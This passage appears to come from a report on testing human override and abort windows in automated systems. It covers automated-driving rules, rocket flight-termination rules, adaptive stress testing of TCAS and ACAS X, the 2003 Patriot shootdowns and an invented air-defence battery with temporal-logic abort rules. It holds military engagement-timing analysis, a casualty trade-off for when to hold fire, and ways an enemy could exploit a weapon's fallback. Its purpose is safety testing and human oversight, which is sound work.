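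Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily take over well. *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers received a warning either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse, checking their mirrors less and braking more. Judged by reaction time alone, the shorter warning would have looked better.

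An abort test should therefore record not only when the operator pressed the button, but also whether they stopped the right engagement and let justified ones continue. Regulation 157 has a limited requirement of this kind. If a driver responds to a request by taking hold of the steering wheel, the system can hand over control only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking at the road ahead.

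### The newer UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules cover vehicles that need no human to take over, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The UN regulation among them is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation will be considered adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. The forum's June agenda also included changes to Regulation 157, according to the Council of the EU.

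A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This suits systems that differ widely and change with every software update, since a fixed number might be wrong for many of them. But it is harder for outsiders to check. They can test a ten-second rule with a stopwatch, but they need access to the safety case to know what time the manufacturer has assumed and why.

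Defence officials face the same choice. The launch rule is a useful middle course because it requires the operator to measure the delay and use it to place the limits, rather than setting a single delay for every rocket.

### What counts as a safe fallback

A *minimal risk condition* is the state an automated car should reach when it can't complete a trip. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European project's glossary, defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping doesn't remove the risk, since a car standing in a motorway lane at night is still unsafe.

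How much risk a fallback has to remove can depend on what the designers chose to build. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes between the condition a system can attain and the one people could reasonably expect. Suppose an automated car has an empty hard shoulder beside it, but its software can't change lanes. The best condition it can attain is a stop in its lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because that definition doesn't excuse the system's limits. Like the attainable condition, the design qualifier in Senator Kelly's bill lets a system's limits lower the standard, so a tester should judge a weapon's fallback by what its mission and surroundings allow.

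The new UN rules do not fully settle this. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder and driving to a parking space as possible outcomes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft did not define an unsafe place or require manufacturers to report a stop in one. A manufacturer could therefore report that its cars always reached the fallback, even if some had stopped in unsafe places such as level crossings.

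Under Part 450, ending a flight must not increase the total risk to the public compared with letting the rocket continue. If tracking data disappear while a healthy rocket is passing over a populated area, the FAA advises waiting to end the flight until the rocket would have passed, because breaking it up could drop debris on the people below.

The agency gives an example of a rocket that flies from Virginia across part of South America. Suppose the last moment when its debris would still miss land is 230 seconds after launch, and an abort takes 2 seconds. The operator then has to decide by second 228 whether to let the rocket cross. Once it is over land, an abort may no longer be the safer choice, so the operator checks the rocket's condition while an abort would still keep the debris off land.

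### When an enemy is attacking

The main objection to applying these rules to weapons is that a weapon facing an enemy may have no safe fallback. A car can stop and a rocket can fall into the sea, but if the airfield battery holds fire and the aircraft turns out to be a bomber, people on the airfield may die. The differences are easiest to see side by side:

| | When the clock starts | Time required | What happens if the person does nothing |
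|---|---|---|---|
| Launch with a safety officer | The rocket breaks a flight rule | The operator measures the delay and moves the line to allow for it | The rocket flies on |
| Launch with an automatic system | The rocket breaks a flight rule | The same, with a smaller uncertainty | The system ends the flight |
| Automated lane keeping | The car asks the driver to take over | At least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop | The car stops |
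| Airfield battery | The alert appears | None; the launch comes 12 seconds later | The missile launches |

The objection is strong for a weapon that intercepts missiles already on their way to a crowded base, where holding fire can be as deadly as firing at the wrong target. But the right default depends on how likely the target is to be hostile. Suppose that 20 people would die if the battery held fire against a bomber, and 5 would die if it shot down a helicopter. If only these deaths counted, holding fire would lead to fewer deaths on average whenever the chance that the aircraft is hostile is below 20 percent. The chance may be far higher than that during a raid, and far lower on a quiet day near a medical route, so a commander could select a default for each situation beforehand. The law of war would still limit the choice, because a commander can't simply add up lives.

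An enemy can also exploit a weapon's fallback, a problem that rocket launches don't really have. If the battery always holds fire for aircraft on the medical route, an attacker will eventually fly along it. The best fallback in peacetime may therefore fail a test against an enemy that adapts, which is a good reason not to copy a civil fallback directly.

The objection is much weaker for weapons that attack targets posing no immediate threat. A loitering munition above a parked truck can usually climb away or crash in an empty field, and the result is a missed target. Where no fallback exists during the engagement, commanders could follow regulators' example by making the decision earlier or restricting where the machine may operate. Rocket operators check the vehicle before it crosses land, and automated lane keeping works only on roads without pedestrians. Commanders could similarly allow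 automatic firing only after they have closed the medical route, or only while an attack is under way.

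## Aircraft collision avoidance: stress tests with a human delay built in

Large airliners carry a computer that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come too close. The pilots have well under a minute to act, and the aircraft may collide if they do nothing. As at the airfield, safety depends on a person responding in time to an automatic alert. Engineers have searched for failures in these systems using simulations that include the pilot's delay, and have published detailed results.

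### From alert to climb

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by querying their radio transponders. It estimates the time until each aircraft is closest by dividing its distance by the closing speed. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS, the pilots can receive two alerts. A *traffic advisory*, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point depending on altitude, prompts them to look for the other aircraft and prepare. A *resolution advisory*, 15 to 35 seconds before, is an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that they don't send both aircraft the same way.

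TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by predicting how far apart each would put the aircraft. The prediction assumes that the pilot starts to manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the first resolution advisory and within 2.5 seconds of any later one.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level toward each other at 8,000 feet. At that altitude, TCAS issues its resolution advisory 25 seconds before their closest point and is designed to provide at least 350 feet of vertical separation. Only one aircraft climbs. Its pilot reacts after 5 seconds, takes about 3 more to reach the required climb rate of 25 feet per second, and ends up about 460 feet above the other aircraft. Each extra second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet, so a pilot who takes 10 seconds to react gains only about 335 feet. To reach 350 feet, the pilot has to start climbing within 9.4 seconds. That is the window, and a response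 budget of 5 seconds leaves a margin of 4.4 seconds.

Earlier alerts would increase the margin but also produce more false alarms. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers built collision avoidance systems that worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would give so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that crews would stop trusting them.

The airliner version of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, gives pilots the same kinds of advisory but chooses them differently (Stroeve, 2025, *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*). Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they gave a computer a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, and the computer worked out in advance the best advisory for each situation. The design therefore depends on assumptions about how pilots respond.

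### Alert times for drones

The pilot of a large drone sits on the ground and can't look out of the window for other aircraft. A detect-and-avoid system has to warn the pilot before the drone stops being "well clear", meaning before another aircraft enters a protected zone much larger than the distance that counts as a near collision. The American aviation standards body RTCA set alert times for these systems in its standard DO-365. Cone, Wu and Lee, in *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft*, give the required averages for the two alerts that call for action:

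| Alert | What the remote pilot should do | Average time before the drone stops being well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Consult air traffic control, then manoeuvre | 55 seconds |
| Warning | Manoeuvre as soon as possible | 25 seconds |

Engineers already use this as a timely alert requirement. The corrective alert comes earlier partly because the pilot has to talk to someone before acting. A weapon operator who must consult a commander would similarly need a longer window.

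An average alone would be a weak safeguard. Nine alerts of 60 seconds and one of 10 also average 55, and the tenth pilot would have almost no time to consult anyone. According to *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation* (2024), a revised version of the standard also limits how late and how early an alert may come. The limit on late alerts corresponds to the rule proposed for the airfield battery:

always (drone stops being well clear → the alert has been on for at least W seconds)

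The battery's rule did not limit early alerts. A battery that showed an alert for every aircraft on its radar would pass with any value of W, but its operator would soon stop paying attention.

Cone and colleagues measured alert times in 94,093 simulated encounters between a drone and a light aircraft, with nobody responding to the alerts. They counted only encounters in which the drone stopped being well clear, so every alert in the results was one a pilot would have needed to act on, and the requirement could not be met vacuously. With a radar range of 4 nautical miles, the corrective alert came an average of 48 seconds before the drone stopped being well clear, which fails the requirement. With a range of 6 nautical miles, the average was 56 seconds, which passes.

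A smaller protected zone also solved the problem. With one such zone, even the 4-mile radar gave an average of almost 58 seconds, because the time was measured until the other aircraft was closer. The smaller zone may well be safe, and the researchers had good reasons to consider it, since it could allow a lighter radar that would suit smaller drones. But when a weapon's abort window gets longer, a tester should check whether the alert came earlier or somebody loosened the definition of unacceptable damage.

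These measurements can be made without an operator model, and they can't show that 55 seconds is enough for a person. RTCA records that some members of the committee writing the standard worried that they had no formal safety analysis to guide them. While the committee was working, the FAA commissioned a panel to examine the risks.

### A search for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, because a simulated pilot can always cause a near collision by swerving into another aircraft at the last moment. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) presented an early version at an aviation conference in Prague. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out the full method and tested ACAS X prototypes supplied by the FAA.

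One search goes as follows:

1. The simulator places two aircraft in starting positions drawn from a statistical model of American radar data. These positions stay the same throughout the search.
2. At each simulated second, a learning program picks a seed for the simulator's random numbers. The seed determines how the pilots turn, speed up and, if they are not responding to an advisory, climb or descend.
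3. ACAS X issues advisories, and the simulated pilots obey them after a fixed delay of 5 seconds for the first and 3 seconds for later ones.
4. The run ends when the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, which counts as a near collision, or after 50 steps.
5. The program receives a score, which it uses to choose the seeds for the next run.

The score has two parts. The first is a reward if the aircraft nearly collide, or otherwise a penalty equal to the smallest distance between them. The second is the sum of the logarithms of the likelihood of the pilots' actions at each step. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so a higher sum means the whole sequence of actions was more likely.

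Suppose one near collision needs three manoeuvres that each have a 50 percent chance, and another needs two with a 90 percent chance and one with a 1 percent chance. The first sequence has a probability of 12.5 percent and the second 0.8 percent, so the program selects the first. Ordinary falsification would select whichever brought the aircraft closer together. Once this program has found a near collision, it searches only for a more likely one rather than a closer one.

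The learning method is a tree search in which each choice of seed is a branch. The program spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well but still tries some new ones. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the program can return to any earlier moment by replaying them, and engineers can replay any failure it finds. The method can test software without access to its internal workings, which suited ACAS X because the FAA had supplied it only in compiled form.

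### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues ran four sets of searches. In the last two, the program gave two simulators the same seeds and received the highest reward when one system failed and the other did not.

| What the program looked for | Starting encounters | Runs per encounter | Encounters in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X fails, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
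| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, purely random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time.

The 18 percent figure comes from a program that searched for failures from starting positions that were already dangerous, so it is not ACAS X's failure rate across all encounters. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of almost six million simulated encounters that were not steered toward failure. In that study, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

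The researchers kept the ten best runs from each encounter and counted 28 near collisions for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS, or 39 percent more. But runs from the same encounter may be nearly identical, so the 10 and 22 encounters in the table are probably a better basis for comparing the two systems. ACAS X did better by both measures, as it did in the random simulations.

The paired search could also be used on weapon software. After an update that slows the battery's classifier, a tester could search for engagements in which only the old version left the operator enough time to intervene.

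### What the pilots' delay did

Many of the failures depended on what happened in the seconds before the pilot responded. In one encounter, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to one aircraft. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's 5-second delay, so the pilot then climbed toward the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot needed time to respond to the reversal as well, and a near collision followed.

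Delay also made TCAS advisories counterproductive in one encounter, where two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed, and the pilots brought them back together by following those advisories. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft had crossed a second time before the pilots reacted, and they came too close on the third crossing. ACAS X avoided this by alerting slightly earlier and keeping its advisories unchanged.

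In other encounters ACAS X alerted too late. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, fast enough to rise 400 feet in 5 seconds. ACAS X told its pilot to level off, but it was too late to avoid a near collision. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted both aircraft earlier and prevented the near collision. ACAS X waits longer to reduce unnecessary alerts, and it roughly halved the number of alerts in the simulations that Lee and colleagues cite. In encounters like this one, however, the wait leaves pilots too little time to respond.

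Some simulated pilots did the opposite of what ACAS X advised, but only during the delay, because the pilot model made them comply perfectly afterwards. ACAS X handled most of these cases, and usually only a very aggressive wrong manoeuvre led to a near collision.

The most useful finding for the designers involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages, then got identical instructions and flew toward one another without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem, and engineers were working on it for both systems. The development team received the results, which contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X. RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

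Other failures were not clearly worth fixing. ACAS X could guard against sudden swerves by alerting earlier, but pilots would then get more alerts in ordinary traffic. The pilot model probably also made such swerves look too likely, because it left out traffic advisories, which tell pilots that another aircraft is nearby and make them less likely to swerve into it.

### Errors the search could not find

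In 2001, two aircraft nearly collided in mid-air over Japan, and in July 2002, two collided over Überlingen, Germany. According to the FAA, pilots in both cases manoeuvred opposite to the advisory on their display. The search by Lee and colleagues could not have produced a pilot who kept doing this, because the model forced every pilot to comply within seconds.

After these events, engineers changed TCAS so that it could reverse its advice in more situations. They also changed the alert "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to "Level off, level off". The original alert meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. An operator model that represents a person only as a delay would not have revealed this problem, because these pilots could respond quickly and still do the wrong thing.

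Stroeve's simulations allow for more kinds of human variation. He ran four sets of 50,000 encounters in which the simulated pilots could differ in how quickly and strongly they responded and, in some versions, whether they responded at all. The pilots' performance affected the risk of a near collision far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X.

Even a realistic spread of delays changes the result. In Stroeve's model, pilots' delay in responding to a first advisory is 2.5 seconds plus a variable part that also averages 2.5 seconds, so the average delay is still 5 seconds. In the example at 8,000 feet, where the pilot had 9.4 seconds, about 1.7 percent of these pilots would start too late to reach 350 feet, compared with none if every pilot took exactly 5 seconds.

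A late response can also be worse than no response. In one of Stroeve's encounters, two aircraft were descending toward the same altitude. When both pilots responded normally, they passed 659 feet apart vertically. When the second pilot ignored the advisories, ACAS X told the first to climb, and they passed 450 feet apart. But when the second pilot responded slowly, the second aircraft began to level off just as ACAS X switched to telling it to descend. The first aircraft was already climbing, and the two nearly collided. Tests that covered only a prompt response and no response would have missed this danger.

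Abort tests should therefore cover the whole range of delays, particularly for weapons that react when the operator does not answer. For example, a battery might reassign a target to a second launcher if no answer arrives within 8 seconds. An abort at second 9 could then stop the first launcher but not the second.

If designers use the same operator model to build and test a system, Stroeve warns, they may tune the system to suit the simulated pilots. He wants certifying authorities to use independent models. He found some evidence of overtuning in another part of the simulation. The usual, simpler method adds altimeter errors to the results after each run. When he simulated the errors during the run instead, in encounters with horizontal turns, the estimated risk rose by 63 percent for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, and 5.6 percent for TCAS. He suggests as a possible explanation that engineers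 had tuned ACAS X with the simpler method. A weapon's manufacturer could likewise tune its alert software to suit the operator model if it supplied both.

Following the guidance perfectly can also cause failures. Stroeve also simulated remote pilots who followed the guidance of ACAS Xu, the version for drones, with a total delay of 12 seconds. In one encounter, a drone kept turning away from another drone and back toward its route without ever getting past. The two stayed more than a kilometre apart, so a search for near collisions would have missed this failure. A tester also needs to check that the drone eventually gets past.

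### People in more recent searches

Recent search tools vary in how much human behavior they model. The simulated car that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested had no driver who could notice something late. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing for ships, in which a search can vary factors such as weather, sensor noise and hostile actors. The tester would have to add a model of the bridge officer to find failures caused by that officer's slow response.

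*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) comes closer to the abort problem. Its tool, SaFUZZ, tests small drones by generating many scenarios that combine human commands, flight mode changes, automatic failsafes and different timings. It looks for faults such as hazardous mode sequences, and would be a natural way to search for cases where a munition loses a wave-off command while switching from circling to diving. The paper leaves closer study of control handovers to future work.

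Lee and colleagues suggest making the pilot's response random in future searches. The program could then choose a slow or disobedient pilot, and the score would reflect how likely such a pilot is. This would remove the restriction that prevented the search from finding a case like Überlingen, but it requires a probability for each kind of error. If the tester sets the probability of a contrary response too low, the search may rank it below failures that matter less. Aviation has decades of recorded advisories from which to estimate these probabilities. Much less data exists for weapon operators, so the few well-documented failures are especially valuable.

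## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a veto that was not used in time

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a computer classifies aircraft and missiles for a small crew. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

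In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) notes that operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. The point of no return therefore comes after launch, unlike at the invented airfield, where nobody could recall a missile. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

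*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, also describes a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and its pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

### The Tornado: about a minute to decide

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a nearby Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, a symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault and did not answer the battery's query. The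 crew launched a missile, which killed both men on board the Tornado.

The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The ministry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, but uses the word to mean that the battery was cut off from its battalion headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

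The ministry does not state which mode the system was in. It writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person authorised the shot in semi-automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic". In automatic mode, the crew would have had to use their veto to save the Tornado, whereas in semi-automatic mode they would only have had to do nothing.

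A separate investigation by US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18: "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could then select a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

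On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

| Moment | Launchers | Mode | What a launch still required |
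|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false track | Standby | Automatic | A target and a ready launcher |
| The false track appears | Standby | Automatic | A ready launcher |
| A battery carries out the order | Ready | Automatic | Nothing |

The first available launcher fired. The interceptor has its own seeker for the last part of its flight, and since there was no ballistic missile, it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The hit killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

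Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gave a different account. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This account does not mention standby or automatic mode.

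The two accounts may describe the same order. Hawley himself considers the "ready" order equivalent to an order to engage, and a short public summary could have called it an order to launch. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but did not explain how. The accounts of what happened to the director are also compatible. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, so senior officers may have rejected the board's recommendation.

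Hawley's version is probably right. He discussed the findings with the officer who led the Army's inquiry and spoke with one of its lead technical specialists. But the detail about the launchers rests on his word, because the official summary doesn't confirm it and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified.

### Replaying both incidents against three rules

Two of the rules, the guaranteed abort time and the timely alert of at least W seconds, are the same as for the airfield battery. The third requires a new confirmation after a mode change, so that nobody can start a launch just by switching the system into a state where it can fire.

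| Rule | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed abort time | Untested, as no account mentions an abort order | Untested, for the same reason |
| Timely alert | Possibly satisfied, depending on W and on how soon the crew fired | Cannot be judged without times |
| Fresh confirmation after a mode change | Untested, as no account mentions a mode change | Broken on Hawley's account; satisfied on Central Command's if the launch order came after the launchers were ready |

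The requirements marked "untested" were satisfied only vacuously. The outcome would have been the same whether the launchers and missiles could abort within a second or not at all.

In the F/A-18 case, the Army board blamed the director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch, on the grounds that enough evidence was available at the time. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and does not believe the launch crew knew that they had engaged an aircraft. The public accounts don't give the times a tester would need to settle the dispute: when the missile was launched, when it hit, how long an abort command took to work, and when evidence against a ballistic missile appeared on the director's screen. If that evidence appeared 5 seconds before the last moment when an abort command could work, for example, an operator who needed 10 seconds to respond could not have used it.

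#### What a longer wait would have done

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute, five times as long as the window at the airfield. With the airfield's response budget of 13 seconds, the margin would have been +47 seconds. But the ministry does not report how long the symbol had been on the display when the crew fired, and a crew trained to engage early may have used only part of the minute. If they fired after 20 seconds, the launch would satisfy a rule with W set to 13 seconds but break it if W were 30.

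The inquiry's finding about reclassification is a good reason to apply the rule even to launches that a person has authorised. A tester could object that this fails a crew for deciding quickly, when nobody deprived them of time in semi-automatic mode. But a minimum wait also gives the radar time to collect more evidence. The Tornado's descent fitted the profile of a missile for a while, and a longer W might have blocked the launch until it no longer did, even if the crew had learned nothing more. A real anti-radiation missile, however, gets closer during the wait, and the crew may lose the chance of a second shot. W therefore has to end while a launch can still protect the battery.

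The crew could also have used the time to ask someone with a better picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them identify the Tornado as friendly. A battery that can reach headquarters only through its neighbour needs more time to ask than one with a direct link, so W should depend on the state of the battery's communications.

For the F/A-18, it is unclear when the clock for the abort window should start. The operators could see a missile track, but while the launchers were on standby, the track did not warn of an imminent launch. The operators needed a warning that the system would fire as soon as a launcher became ready. If the clock started when the track appeared, an engagement could pass the test even though the operators had almost no warning of the launch itself.

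#### A fresh confirmation

A simple version of the confirmation rule is:

always (release → a person has confirmed this engagement since the system last became able to fire)

The order that makes the system able to fire cannot count as the confirmation. Otherwise, "Bring your launchers to ready" would satisfy the rule without preventing the mistake.

This version is too strict for automatic mode, because a person would have to confirm every later engagement as well. A narrower version covers only targets that the system has already selected when the change happens:

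always (system becomes able to fire → no release at any target already selected until a person confirms it)

The system could then engage new targets automatically. Under a heavy attack, one confirmation could cover every target on the list, so the delay would not grow with the number of missiles.

"Becomes able to fire" has to cover more than launchers leaving standby. If an operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode while a target is awaiting approval, the switch could release a missile in the same way. Restoring a lost link could also release one if the system stored a launch command while the link was down.

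Testing each state separately could miss this fault. A battery correctly holds fire when its launchers are on standby or when they are ready but there is no target, and a ready battery in automatic mode fires when a missile appears, as designed. The unexpected launch happens only if a target is already being tracked when the launchers become ready. An automated search should find the fault quickly if it can vary the time of the "ready" order. The fault appears whenever that order comes while a target is being tracked, which is a much wider window than the five-millisecond gap in which the wave-off gets lost.

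The tester would first have to think of using standby as a safety catch, though, a practice commanders adopted in the ten days between the two shootdowns. A policy of retesting after every software update would not have triggered a new test, because only the procedure had changed. Changes in how crews use a weapon should therefore also require new tests.

A confirmation might not have saved White. In Central Command's account, the operators were growing more certain, so they might well have confirmed the launch. Their certainty was partly misplaced, because the second battery's report may not have been independent evidence. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. In Hawley's account, a confirmation had a better chance of helping, because the director had not yet decided to fire and would have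 had a few more seconds to query the track.

### A crew that supervises in name only

Hawley argues that the Army should have expected such incidents. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Early studies, including his own, found that it handled ambiguous situations too poorly for use against aircraft, and the Army's original guidance was not to use it. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army became overconfident in it. Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 paper. In the following years, the Army reduced crew training and experience.

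His main argument is that people are bad at what supervision demands of them. An operator in automatic mode has little to do for long periods but must stay alert and keep track of the wider situation to know when to step in. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When something unusual happens, operators notice it later and take longer to respond than if they had been controlling the system all along.

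Short training made this worse. Crews qualified for duty by passing fixed drills and had little practice in deciding when the computer was wrong. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if human control is specified in the manual.

Patriot crews' lack of practice with false alarms was especially dangerous because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, but only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. An error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false alarms, so roughly one in five alarms would have been false. In the war, two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Although the computer was almost always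 right about friendly aircraft, a crew that had learned to trust every alarm was badly prepared for such a large share of alarms to be false.

Hawley's account is a practitioner's retrospective and gives no measured reaction times for Patriot crews. He also concedes that his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but weak at predicting when and how often. A tester can use his argument to decide what to vary in a trial, such as the number of uneventful hours before an alarm and whether the crew has already had a false alarm. The reaction times would have to come from measurements.

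*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the computer. It blames a development process that left testing by operators until the design was almost impossible to change. This argument is more convincing for the F/A-18, where the system let an order to prepare trigger a launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the British inquiry concluded that a delay would probably have led to the aircraft being reclassified. A crew trained to question the display and wait might therefore have saved the Tornado without any new equipment.

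### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles during the invasion, but no further ballistic missiles arrived, so the arrangement was not tested against them. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

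The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added more oversight of engagement decisions. Its training began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to check the computer's classification. But the Army did not make the training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley reports that similar incidents kept occurring in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Unscripted trials are therefore worth the extra cost, because a crew that knows the script can pass without using judgment.

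The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control over major actions, through changes to software, displays and training. It expected future wars to be harder because Patriot crews would have to defend against missiles and aircraft at the same time.

### When there is no time to approve each shot

The case for automatic mode is strong when the targets are ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

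Hawley, despite his criticism, agrees that such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control each step, and that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried. He also warns about operators who trust the computer too little and interfere when it needs to act quickly. The Air Force's approval rule protects friendly aircraft, but by his account there is often too little time to obtain authorisation for a shot at a ballistic missile, which can leave troops on the ground undefended.

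A compromise that required approval for shots at aircraft but allowed automatic fire at ballistic missiles would not have protected White, because the computer had classified the false track as a ballistic missile. An exemption based on target type relies on the classification that the operator is supposed to check.

Commanders could instead allow automatic fire only after a different kind of sensor has also detected the missile. The crew would not have to approve each shot, and an error in one radar could not trigger a launch by itself. But this requires reliable links between air defence systems, and the Defense Science Board found that in 2003 a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

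## A worked example: searching for failures in a supervised air-defence system

This example uses an invented missile battery that defends a port, with invented figures simple enough to check by hand. The battery's radar usually detects an aircraft 40 kilometres away. Its software launches an interceptor once the aircraft is 15 kilometres away, unless the battery's one operator aborts. Nobody can recall the interceptor after launch.

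An aircraft flying toward the port at 300 metres per second takes about 83 seconds to cover the 25 kilometres between detection and launch. The software needs 10 seconds to classify it before an alert appears. The operator needs 30 seconds to understand the alert, decide and press the abort button, and the command needs 2 seconds to reach the launcher and stop it:

83.3 − 10 − 30 − 2 = 41.3 seconds

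The abort window runs from the alert at second 10 to the launch at second 83.3, so it is 73.3 seconds long. The response budget is 32 seconds, which leaves a margin of about 41 seconds.

A faster aircraft, at 900 metres per second, might fly so low that the radar first detects it at 25 kilometres. It then reaches the launch distance in 11.1 seconds. The alert still appears at second 10, so the window is 1.1 seconds and the margin is about −31.

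The simulator should include the classification software, even though it doesn't fire anything, because every second it takes shortens the operator's window. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

### Two rules and a score

Two rules for the battery follow from the directive's clauses and the wave-off rule for loitering munitions:

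always (launch → the alert for that aircraft has been on the screen for the last 32 seconds)

always (abort pressed → from 2 seconds later, no launch at that aircraft until a person authorises one)

Papers on falsification usually write "always" as G, for "globally", and "not" as ¬. In that notation, the alert rule is:

G (¬alert → G[0,32] ¬launch)

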